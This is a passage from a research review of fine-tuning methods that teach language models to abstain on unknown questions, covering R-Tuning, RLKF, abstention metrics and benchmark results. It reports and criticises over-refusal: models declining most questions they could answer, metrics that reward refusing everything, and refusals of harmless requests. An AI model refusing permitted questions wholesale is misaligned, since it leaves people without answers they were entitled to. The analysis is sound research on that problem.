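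PaLM learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already had. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to then the unknown examples did almost no harm. After that, accuracy fell as the model learned them, and the researchers fitted a straight line to the relationship:

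accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (K/N) − 8.3 × (U/N)

N is the number of training examples, K is how many known examples the model has learned so far, and U is how many unknown ones it has learned. If half of the examples are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves. Measured accuracy fell by about the same amount, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

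Training PaLM only on unknown facts also made it fail questions that it had always answered correctly at temperature 0. It still answered 95.6% of such questions correctly when training was stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat-13B on reference answers, about a quarter of which the model could hardly have known. After two epochs, its accuracy on 1,000 simple questions that it had written and answered correctly before fine-tuning fell from 100% to 87.7%. When they replaced the unknown answers with apologies, accuracy fell only to 95.9%.

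The harm to R-Tuning is probably smaller than these results suggest. R-Tuning trains for only one epoch, which leaves the model little time to learn unknown facts. It also tests the model only once on each question, so D₀ includes many questions that the model sometimes gets right, and keeping the answers to those can help. PaLM reached 43.6% accuracy when trained only on questions that it sometimes got right at temperature 0, compared with 40.5% when trained only on those it always got right. The case for removing the answer is strongest for questions that the model never gets right.

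The Technion and Google researchers also took the training set in which half the examples were unknown to the model and replaced those examples' target answers with "I don't know". The percentages in this table are shares of all test questions, calculated from their results.

| Targets for unknown questions | When training stopped | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
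| Correct answer | After 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | After 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

Replacement cut wrong answers by more than half and reduced the loss of correct answers from long training from 4 points to 2. It still produced fewer correct answers than ordinary fine-tuning at both stopping points. The researchers tested only one model.

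### Why the new facts do harm

One explanation, from Schulman, is that training on unknown answers teaches the model to guess. The PaLM results fit this explanation, because learning unknown facts of one type, such as where something is located, also hurt accuracy on types of fact absent from the training data. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that new facts do harm mainly by overwriting similar old ones.

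They reproduced the effect with newer open models, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Accuracy on known facts kept out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown ones. To find the cause, they taught the model invented facts about entities with realistic names, such as a city called "Bergadena", and about entities named with random strings of characters. The realistic names caused errors about real places, while the random strings caused almost none, even with a million new facts. This counts against the explanation that the model was simply learning to guess, because both kinds of name should then have done similar harm.

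Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about two points with self-distillation. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts together, penalizing it whenever its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without self-distillation.

If learning a new fact can overwrite an old one, padding an answer with "I am unsure" won't prevent that, although it may stop the model from learning false confidence. Replacing the answer avoids the overwriting because the model is never taught the fact. Self-distillation might make padding safer, but Kaplan and colleagues designed it for ordinary answers rather than R-Tuning's targets.

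### How a target spreads to other questions

Neither padding nor replacement would be much use if it changed only the model's replies to its training questions. Kang and colleagues offer an account of how targets affect new ones. When a model can't work out the right response to an unfamiliar training example, it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of response such examples usually have. The best single response to all of them is

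P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target or reward for example i, and L is the loss. The minimum is over response distributions P that ignore the question. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". In supervised fine-tuning it is simply the mix of targets on the unfamiliar examples, and they predicted that a model would fall back on it when it met an unfamiliar question in testing.

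A test of this used Llama 2 7B on MMLU. One training set spread the correct options evenly over A, B, C and D. The other did the same for familiar questions, but for unfamiliar ones, half the correct options were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set moved towards giving each letter a quarter of the probability, while the model trained on the second moved towards splitting it equally between B and C.

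An experiment on TriviaQA compared three sets of training targets. When every target was the correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the target for unfamiliar training questions was "I don't know", the model instead abstained more as questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" targets were assigned without regard to familiarity, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

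That last comparison kept the number of refusals fixed and changed only their placement, so placement alone decided whether abstention was selective. This partly fills a gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiment with borrowed labels, where both the number and the placement changed. But Kang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so they did not measure how much better a model's own labels are than another model's, which would overlap heavily with its own.

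On this account, a model trained by replacement should fall back on "I don't know", while one trained by padding should fall back on a plausible answer followed by "I am unsure". Both replies contain a warning, but the padded one also contains a false statement.

The same principle applies when the model is trained with a reward instead of a target text. In one experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points, and a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. Answering could never score lower than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining to 0. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when p, the probability of a correct answer, exceeds 0.6, and the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. Because the rewards set the threshold, nobody had to label the questions in advance.

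### Degrees of confidence

"I am unsure" covers a model that is right 45% of the time as well as one that is never right. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation of R-Tuning. Yang and colleagues tried finer targets, with their usual threshold of one correct answer in ten. In all their methods, a question with no correct answers gets an apology. They differ in what they do with the rest:

- Absolute uses one of the model's own correct answers, with nothing added.
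- Confidence-Num puts a percentage in front of that answer, taken from the model's success rate.
- Confidence-Verb uses phrases instead, from "I'm really not sure about this" up to "I'm absolutely certain that".
- Multisample turns all ten attempts into training examples, keeping each correct answer and replacing each wrong one with an apology.

They trained Llama-2-Chat-13B on TriviaQA questions and scored it on three measures. Prudence is how often the trained model abstains on questions that the initial model failed and the trained model still doesn't get right. Over-conservativeness is how often it abstains on questions that the initial model got right. Accuracy counts any reply that contains the correct answer, even if the reply also contains an apology.

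| Method | Prudence (%) | Over-conservativeness (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 73.7 |
| Instruction only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence-Num | 61.1 | 12.4 | 69.8 |
| Confidence-Verb | 58.9 | 10.7 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 68.9 |

Confidence-Verb gives the best balance. Its abstention rate on questions the model couldn't answer was 11 percentage points higher than Absolute's, while its over-conservativeness was less than one point higher. This is a little surprising because the two methods use the same kind of apology for unknown questions and differ only on known ones. Learning to distinguish 20% confidence from 90% apparently also helps a model recognize when its confidence should be 0%. The advantage was larger on 1,000 questions asking who wrote a particular 2023 scientific paper, which the model could not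 have known. Absolute abstained on 34.2% of these, Confidence-Verb on 79.9% and Confidence-Num on 87.3%.

Multisample's high prudence is more simply explained by its higher threshold for answering. If a model is right once in ten attempts, Absolute trains it to answer, while Multisample trains it on nine apologies and one answer. Because Yang and colleagues tested at temperature 0, Multisample's threshold is in effect about one half, compared with 0.1 for Absolute.

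They did not check whether the stated confidence was accurate, for instance whether answers marked "90%" were right nine times in ten. Their scores show that graded targets improve the decision to abstain, but do not show whether a user can trust the percentages.

Later work has reduced the number of checked answers needed to train graded confidence. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, first train a model to predict how consistent its own answers are, which requires no reference answers. They then correct these predictions using 1,000 questions with checked answers, about 0.18% of the full set, and get close to the results of training on all of it. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* weights each training example according to how well the model knows it, and adds an "I don't know" marker after the answer only when the knowledge score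 is zero.

### Ranking replies instead of prescribing one

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, train a model on comparisons between replies. They want a correct answer to rank above a refusal, and a refusal above a wrong answer. Their method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), samples several answers to each question and builds one pair:

- If all the answers are correct, a correct answer ranks above a refusal.
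- If some are correct, a correct answer ranks above a wrong one.
- If none are correct, a refusal ranks above a wrong answer.

When there is no reference answer, answering ranks above refusing if more than half of the samples agree, and below refusing if fewer than half do.

A separate reward model learns from these pairs to score replies. Its loss on each pair is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the score of the preferred reply, r⁻ is the score of the other, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as r⁺ − r⁻ grows. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write replies that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from the initial model.

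The reward model needs pairs like these because ordinary preference data teach it to favour answering. A reward model trained only on general helpfulness data ranked refusals above wrong answers for 27.3% of the problems that the language model couldn't solve in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Adding the new pairs raised this to 64.9%.

Xu and colleagues compared training Llama 2-Chat 7B with RLKF and with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred reply from each arithmetic pair. These percentages of all test questions are calculated from their accuracy and truthfulness scores.

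| Test | Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Cautious prompt only | 24.1 | 31.0 | 44.9 |
| Arithmetic | Supervised fine-tuning | 52.4 | 37.8 | 9.8 |
| Arithmetic | RLKF | 31.9 | 11.9 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K | Cautious prompt only | 10.4 | 35.7 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | Supervised fine-tuning | 4.7 | 15.5 | 79.8 |
| GSM8K | RLKF | 17.0 | 40.4 | 42.6 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning makes the model too cautious on unfamiliar material, where it declined four questions in five. But the comparison favours RLKF, which was trained on 3,000 GSM8K problems (without their answers), while the supervised model was trained on none. On arithmetic, the supervised model gave many more correct answers and scored higher on the researchers' own combined measure of reliability, by 61.2 to 56.5. RLKF makes fewer errors on arithmetic, so the better method depends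 on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

The case for a trained reward model over a simple fixed reward is stronger. When Xu and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, the model got 27.6% of the arithmetic questions right and 32.4% wrong, both worse than with RLKF. RLKF also worked on TriviaQA, where it cut wrong answers from 38.8% to 18.1% and correct answers from 58.9% to 50.1%, compared with the initial model without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation).

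### When the prompt stops mentioning refusal

A model trained to decline can end up doing so only when its prompt tells it to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which told it to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They advise developers to put an explicit instruction in the system prompt.

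The experiment used unanswerable questions rather than questions that one model had failed, so it doesn't show that model-specific abstention would vanish too. Wang and colleagues report it briefly and don't explain the collapse. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only replies that the model already sometimes produces. If the model never declined without the instruction, there was no refusal to reward. Supervised fine-tuning includes refusals in the training data, so abstention taught that way might be more durable.

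The supervised results above don't settle this. Yang and colleagues trained and tested with the same prompt, which told the model it could decline. With R-Tuning's padding, the model expresses doubt only after someone adds the "are you sure" prompt, so a user who reads just the first part of the reply sees an ordinary answer.

Instructions also have a large effect on models without any special training to abstain. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Llama 2-Chat declined 1.6% of the GSM8K problems with no system prompt and 53.9% with its default cautious prompt. Its accuracy on the problems it attempted fell from 25.0% to 22.6%, so it was not selectively declining the ones it would have got wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) raised and lowered models' overall refusal rates on factual questions by changing how strongly the prompt encouraged refusal and how many of its worked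 examples showed a refusal.

The format of the question can have a similar effect. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models often chose an extra option labelled "Unknown" on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, and they chose it just as often when the researchers renamed it "Cerulean". Yang and colleagues' trained models instead abstained too rarely on MMLU, which offered no such option. Confidence-Verb's prudence there was only 2.6%, although the prompt still allowed the model to decline.

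A model may also refuse and answer in the same reply. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) covers questions about images that don't contain the necessary information. Further training raised refusal rates to almost 100%, but some replies contained both a refusal and an attempted answer. Anyone counting refusal phrases would record these replies as abstentions, even though the user still receives a guess.

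## How selective refusal turns into blanket refusal

A model fine-tuned to abstain on questions it would get wrong usually also abstains on some it would have got right. On some tests it shows blanket refusal, abstaining on nearly all questions whether or not it knows the answers. Several common scores reward blanket refusal, so a good published score doesn't prove that a model has learned which questions to refuse.

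### What a model earns by refusing everything

Every reply to a test question is correct, wrong or an abstention. Let C, W and A be the shares of each, so that C + W + A = 1. A model that always refuses has A = 1 and is useless, so a sensible score should put it at or near the bottom.

Abstention F1 doesn't. It treats abstaining as a detection task, in which precision is the share of abstentions that fall on unknown questions and recall is the share of unknown questions on which the model abstains. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If a share u of the test questions is unknown, a model that always refuses has a precision of u and a recall of 1, so

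F1 = 2u/(1 + u)

A model that refuses every question gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the questions are unknown to it and 0.95 when nine in ten are. Llama-2-7b-chat had an F1 of 0.77 on TriviaQA after training on its own knowledge labels, calculated from the counts that Cheng and colleagues published. Always refusing would have scored 0.71 on the same questions.

The truthful rate, which adds correct answers to abstentions on unknown questions, has the same weakness, because a model that always refuses scores u, the share of unknown questions. Llama failed the ten-answer test on 75.35% of the Natural Questions, so a model that refused them all would have scored higher than all six methods that Cheng and colleagues tried, the best of which reached 72.30%. The six methods also rank in the same order by truthful rate as by how many unknown questions they declined.

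Xu and colleagues' combined measure of reliability, which *KARL* also uses under the name Rely, does put the baseline last:

Rely = (1 − A)(1 − W) + A × C

Since 1 − W equals C + A, the formula simplifies to C + A(1 − A). A model that always refuses scores 0, and a model that never refuses scores its accuracy. The term A(1 − A) depends only on how often the model abstains, and it peaks at 0.25 when the model abstains half the time. Past that point, turning a wrong answer into an abstention lowers the score. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two models each answer 30% of the questions correctly. One gets 20% wrong and scores 0.55, while the other gets 15% wrong and scores 0.548.

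Zhu and colleagues proposed the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) to avoid such reversals. They plot the share of correct answers against the share of wrong ones and measure how far the trained model lies from the line that runs from the origin through the initial model. In algebra this is

THS = C − W × (C₀/W₀)

where C₀ and W₀ are the initial model's shares. Always refusing earns 0, and so does the initial model. A model that gives the initial model's answers but withholds some at random also earns 0, because C and W shrink in proportion. A positive score therefore means that training has improved the ratio of correct to wrong answers.

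In THS, the ratio C₀/W₀ sets the penalty for a wrong answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially got 66.8% of the MMLU questions right and 33.1% wrong, so each error cancels about two correct answers. Compared with plain replacement, Zhu and colleagues' own method reduced correct answers by 10.6 points and wrong answers by 12.0 points, yet with this penalty it scored 34.0 and plain replacement scored 20.4. The penalty rises with the model's initial accuracy, which is unrelated to how much an error harms the person who asked.

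All these scores mix how often a model refuses with how well it chooses which questions to refuse. The Refusal Index, from *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, measures only how well it chooses. It is Spearman's rank correlation between the probability that a model refuses a question and the probability that it gets the question wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the question it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

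Estimating both probabilities for every question would take many samples, so the researchers run the test twice instead. In the first pass the model may refuse. In the second, a new prompt requires it to answer the questions it refused. Each question then has two yes-or-no results, one for whether the model refused and one for whether its answer was wrong. The researchers assume that a pair of hidden, normally distributed quantities lies behind these results (a Gaussian copula). They find the correlation ρ between those quantities that makes the observed counts most likely, and convert it to a rank correlation:

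ρₛ = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 of the 100 wrong if it had to answer them all. The index is 0 if 25 of the refused questions are among those it would get wrong, 0.57 if 35 are, and 0.80 if 40 are.

The researchers varied how strongly their prompts encouraged refusal. Across these prompts, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.39 for five models' refusal rates and 0.09 for the index. So a cautious prompt changes how much a model refuses but hardly improves its choice of questions. The index agreed well with a measure that requires 100 samples per question. But the index doesn't measure whether a model refuses too often, since a model can rank questions well and still decline 95% of them.

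The table compares the scores of four invented models. All of them know the same half of the questions and would get the other half wrong if they answered.

| Score | Never refuses | Refuses a random half | Refuses only the unknown half | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention F1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Truthful rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Rely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| THS | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
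| Refusal Index | undefined | 0 | 1 | undefined |

The Refusal Index is undefined for a model that always or never refuses, because it is a correlation and needs some variation in refusals. No single number in the table would be enough for choosing a model, and the plain shares of correct, wrong and abstained replies are more informative than any one of those numbers.

### How many correct answers training removes

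Researchers usually cite the work of Cheng and colleagues as evidence of the damage. Zhu and colleagues summarise it as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. But the starting figures are the shares of questions that Llama-2-7b-chat passed on the strict ten-answer test, whereas the later figures count single answers. With a single attempt, the initial model would almost certainly have got more than 45.05% right. It got 54.0% in Zhu and colleagues' own test, so the real loss was probably larger than the one usually cited.

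A different training method can preserve more of a model's correct answers with the same labels. Cheng and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, using pairs of replies built from those labels. Llama then answered 39.30% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, nearly 11 points more than after supervised fine-tuning. It correctly declined 38.59%, compared with 46.19% after supervised fine-tuning. With an instruction to admit ignorance and no additional training, it had answered 37.36% correctly.

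Fine-tuning itself also causes some of the loss. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary TriviaQA answers, with no refusals in the data, and its correct answers fell from 66.8% to 55.0%. With "I don't know" replacement targets, they fell to 45.4%. On Natural Questions, which neither training set included, correct answers fell from 40.3% to 21.0% with ordinary targets and to 17.2% with replacement targets. The two training sets contained different selections of questions, so these figures only roughly separate the effects of refusals and fine-tuning.

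The most extreme result comes from *KARL*, which reran R-Tuning in 2026 as a baseline for its method. It trained two models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions and replaced the answers to uncertain ones with "I don't know", so its version resembles R-Tuning-R, not R-Tuning's main method. It then tested the models on Natural Questions and on three datasets outside the training data: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The figures are percentages of all questions, and "before" means the initial model with a prompt that allowed it to abstain.

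| Model and test | Correct: before → after | Wrong: before → after | Abstained: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 38.7 → 24.8 | 55.3 → 18.4 | 6.0 → 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 71.6 → 55.4 | 27.1 → 8.7 | 1.3 → 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | 55.8 → 27.9 | 43.9 → 6.5 | 0.3 → 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 81.7 → 10.3 | 18.0 → 1.9 | 0.3 → 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 23.0 → 9.3 | 44.5 → 3.3 | 32.5 → 87.4 |
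| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 49.7 → 35.4 | 33.3 → 4.5 | 17.0 → 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BioASQ | 43.2 → 22.7 | 35.0 → 2.1 | 21.8 → 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 88.0 → 52.6 | 11.1 → 2.4 | 0.9 → 45.0 |

On ARC-Challenge, Llama lost seven out of every eight correct answers after training, and its refusals were hardly selective. It got 84% of the questions it still attempted right, compared with 82% before training. A model that refused 88% of the questions at random would have done almost as well. On the other three tests, the share of Llama's attempts that were correct rose by 14 to 25 percentage points, so its refusals there were excessive but partly selective.

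The abstention rate alone is a poor guide to whether a model refuses selectively. On Natural Questions, Qwen abstained about as often as Llama did on ARC-Challenge, but the share of its attempts that were correct rose from 34% to 74%. Qwen had become extremely cautious, but it was still more likely to answer the questions it would get right.

These numbers call for care because a rival team produced them. *KARL* tried several batch sizes for the reinforcement learning methods but reports only one setting for R-Tuning. It also counts any reply that contains a phrase such as "I don't know" as an abstention, even if the reply goes on to answer. But the collapse on ARC-Challenge is too large for such details to explain easily. In the control, ordinary fine-tuning on Natural Questions left Llama with 77.6% correct on ARC-Challenge, so nearly all of the damage there came from the refusals.

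### Why refusals spread to known questions

One likely cause is that every unknown question gets the same short reply. Cheng and colleagues' refusal begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". If their training questions were about as hard as their test questions, about 43,000 training examples had that refusal as their target. Each of those examples makes the same sentence more probable, whatever the question is about, whereas learning a composer's name does little to help the model answer a question about a river. The model can therefore reduce its loss by making the refusal more probable for all questions, before it has learned anything about which ones should get it.

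Choosing the most probable reply then exaggerates the effect. In a hypothetical training set of 100 questions, 30 share one refusal and 70 have different answers. A model that ignored the question would give the refusal a probability of 30% and each answer 1%, so at temperature 0 it would refuse every time. Real models don't ignore questions they recognize, but Kang and colleagues found that models respond to unfamiliar questions almost as if they had ignored them.

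The idea that the repeated sentence causes the over-refusal is still a conjecture. A direct test would train one model on a single refusal sentence and another on many different ones, with the same labels. The limited evidence suggests that varying the wording would not fix the problem. OpenLLaMA-3B refused nearly all the MMLU questions even though Zhang and colleagues had varied the wording of its refusals. Cheng and colleagues found that the version of Llama-2-70b-chat with the lowest validation loss wrongly refused many known questions, so they used the version from the end of training instead. That would make sense if the model learned to refuse before it learned which questions to refuse, though they suspected that its earlier alignment training was the cause.

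There is better evidence that the number of refusals in the data is a cause. When Cheng and colleagues raised the threshold for a "known" label, more of the targets became refusals and the trained model refused more. The higher threshold also changed which questions had refusals as targets, but the added refusals were for questions that the model got right more often than those already marked unknown. Training on these seems very likely to spread refusal to known questions.

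But a large share of refusals in the training data does not always produce blanket refusal. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions with four refusals for every answer. On ARC-Challenge, the trained model got 79.4% of the questions right, compared with 80.6% before training, and abstained on only about 4%. A very similar model collapsed on the same test in the *KARL* experiment.

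The format of the questions may explain the difference. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are both multiple-choice, so Zhu and colleagues' model had already trained on that format. The *KARL* models had trained only on open questions and saw no multiple-choice ones until the test. Llama may have learned to answer questions that resembled the known ones in its training data and to refuse all others. But the experiments also differ in other ways, including the fine-tuning method. For the MMLU runs, Zhu and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights. Qwen also abstained on only 45% of ARC-Challenge after the same kind of training as Llama, so a change of format doesn't affect every model equally.

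Topic can mislead a model in the same way as format. If a model knows the answers to 80% of the geography questions in its training data and 20% of an equal number of opera questions, it can match 80% of the labels by answering every geography question and refusing every opera question. This rule depends only on the words in the question, whereas matching the remaining labels requires the model to detect which facts it has stored. A model that learns only the topic rule will refuse every opera question, including the 20% it could answer. In an experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, a model predicted which questions another model would answer correctly almost as well as it predicted its own results. This shows that general difficulty can account for much of a model's ability to make such predictions, but not that topic causes over-refusal.

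*KARL* says that supervised methods teach a model to memorize refusal patterns rather than learn the limits of its knowledge. Its results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Zhu and colleagues instead blame the labels, because similar questions can get opposite labels and some labels become outdated during training. Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to refuse every question, for different reasons.

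### When safety training comes first

Training a model to admit ignorance can also make it refuse requests that have nothing to do with missing facts. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, taught three models to abstain on questions they couldn't answer and to decline harmful requests, varying which they taught first. They used Zhu and colleagues' method for the knowledge stage and the FalseReject dataset for the safety stage. FalseReject is designed to improve safety and to reduce needless refusals of harmless requests.

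Each cell in the table gives two percentages. The first is the share of TriviaQA questions that the model answered correctly. The second is the share of harmless requests in the XSTest test set that the model refused. These requests are worded like dangerous ones.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 / 26.4 | 45.3 / 35.3 | 68.2 / 82.8 |
| Knowledge only | 51.6 / 59.6 | 43.8 / 54.8 | 53.3 / 68.6 |
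| Safety only | 48.5 / 12.4 | 39.5 / 20.4 | 45.5 / 79.6 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5 / 15.2 | 44.8 / 18.2 | 67.5 / 32.4 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2 / 74.8 | 41.1 / 65.8 | 43.6 / 84.2 |
| Both mixed together | 37.9 / 16.0 | 40.3 / 22.4 | 42.7 / 35.8 |

Knowledge training alone more than doubled Llama's refusals of harmless requests and raised Qwen's by about 20 points. Gemma's fell, though from a very high starting point. All three models refused far more harmless requests when safety training came before knowledge training (66% to 84%) than when it came after (15% to 32%). Llama's other abilities also suffered when safety training came first. Its score on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 65.5% to 35.3%, compared with 66.6% in the opposite order. The order changed Qwen's and Gemma's maths scores by only two or three points.

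Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses replies in general before knowledge training can make refusals more selective. The safety-only row only partly supports this. Those models gave fewer correct trivia answers than the originals, but they also refused fewer harmless requests. A simpler possibility is that the last training stage has the most influence. Training on FalseReject teaches a model to answer harmless requests, and later training on "I don't know" targets may undo this. Adding harmless requests with normal answers to the knowledge stage would help test this explanation. Mixing all the data together kept refusals of harmless requests fairly low, but it did not solve the problem because it left Llama and Gemma with their lowest trivia scores.

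Son and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism in the models' internal activations. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts, each containing a question about something fictional or unverifiable, a harmful request, and an answerable version of each. They subtracted a model's activations on each answerable prompt from those on its refused counterpart, then averaged the differences to get one direction for ignorance and another for safety. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in every model, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

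Adding either direction to the models' activations generally made them refuse more of the answerable prompts. The effect was large in the trained Llama and small in Gemma. This is evidence that the two kinds of refusal share some internal mechanisms, so strengthening one could strengthen the other. The overlap is only partial, however. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals detected refusals from ignorance with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on refusals from ignorance detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The fictional subjects are also unknown to every model, and Son and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on real facts that only a particular model lacks.

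### Whether the extra refusals are worth it

A developer could accept all these losses and reply that a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. This depends on the price of an error. As before, a correct answer is worth 1 and an abstention 0. If a wrong answer costs λ, a model is worth C − λW per question. Training then pays if

λ > (C₀ − C)/(W₀ − W)

which is the number of correct answers lost for each wrong answer avoided. There is also an upper limit. If λ exceeds C/W, the trained model is worth less than nothing, and refusing every question would be better. The table gives both limits for the R-Tuning results in *KARL*.

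| Model and test | Training pays if λ is above | Refusing everything is better if λ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.88 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | 0.75 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.33 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.50 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BioASQ | 0.62 | 10.8 |
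| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 4.1 | 21.9 |

The developer's reply is well supported on the first three datasets. Despite the heavy refusal, training would be worthwhile in all six tests there even if a wrong answer did only as much harm as a correct one did good. On ARC-Challenge, the initial models were already right more than 80% of the time, so they had few errors to avoid. Training helps there only if an error does more than four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. For Llama, the trained model is the best choice only when this ratio, λ, is between 4.4 and 5.4. Below that range the initial model is better, and above it the user is better off with no model.

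In these comparisons, the initial model rarely abstained, except for Qwen on the open questions. A developer could also tell the model more firmly to decline when it doesn't know, which takes almost no effort. Zhu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct let us compare such an instruction with replacement training. On TriviaQA, the instruction alone gave 53.9% correct answers and 20.8% wrong ones, while training gave 45.4% and 13.2%. Training therefore lost 8.5 points of correct answers to avoid 7.6 points of wrong ones, so it beats the instruction only if λ is above 1.1. The break-even λ on Natural Questions is about the same. On MMLU, training gave 13.9 points more correct answers than the instruction and 4.6 points more wrong ones, so it is better unless λ is above 3.

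All of this assumes that every error on a test is equally harmful and that an abstention does no harm. Someone who asks about a drug dose and someone who asks about a film title would weigh errors differently, and a user who meets constant refusals may stop asking. If a developer can estimate λ, the penalty for an error, the model should answer when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), as explained in the section on thresholds. A penalty of 4.4 gives a threshold of 0.81, which would justify abstaining on questions that the model gets right three times out of four, but not on questions that it always gets right.

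### Current public models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) shows this trade-off in commercial models with a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which sets λ at 1. A model that always refuses scores 0, which would have beaten most models at the launch in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models had a positive score, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13.

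The best models are now far above that baseline. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. It has a net score of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct. A model that always refuses scores 0%, the best possible rate. Claude Fable 5.2 answers all but a few questions correctly, but it gives wrong answers to nearly 60% of the rest. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rates at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. In an earlier 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, another very small model,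 MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate at 1%. Models of that size can store few specialist facts, so they probably reach such low rates by declining most of the questions.

A low hallucination rate can come from good judgement or from blanket refusal, and only the share of correct answers distinguishes the two. Claude Fable 5.2 has a high hallucination rate but is still much more useful than a model that always refuses. Refusing everything would be better only if the harm from one wrong answer outweighed the benefit of six or seven correct ones.

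## Borderline questions and mistaken labels

With a threshold of 0.5, a question the model answers correctly 48% of the time gets the same label as one it never answers correctly, while a question at 52% gets the opposite label. Sampling noise can change the label of a question this close to the threshold. Zhu and colleagues add that two questions can get opposite labels even when the model represents them almost identically. They argue that training on such pairs makes the model refuse too often. Their method, CRaFT, therefore selects which questions to train on instead of sampling them at random, as do the later methods GRAIT and GeoDe.

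### Opposite labels for similar questions

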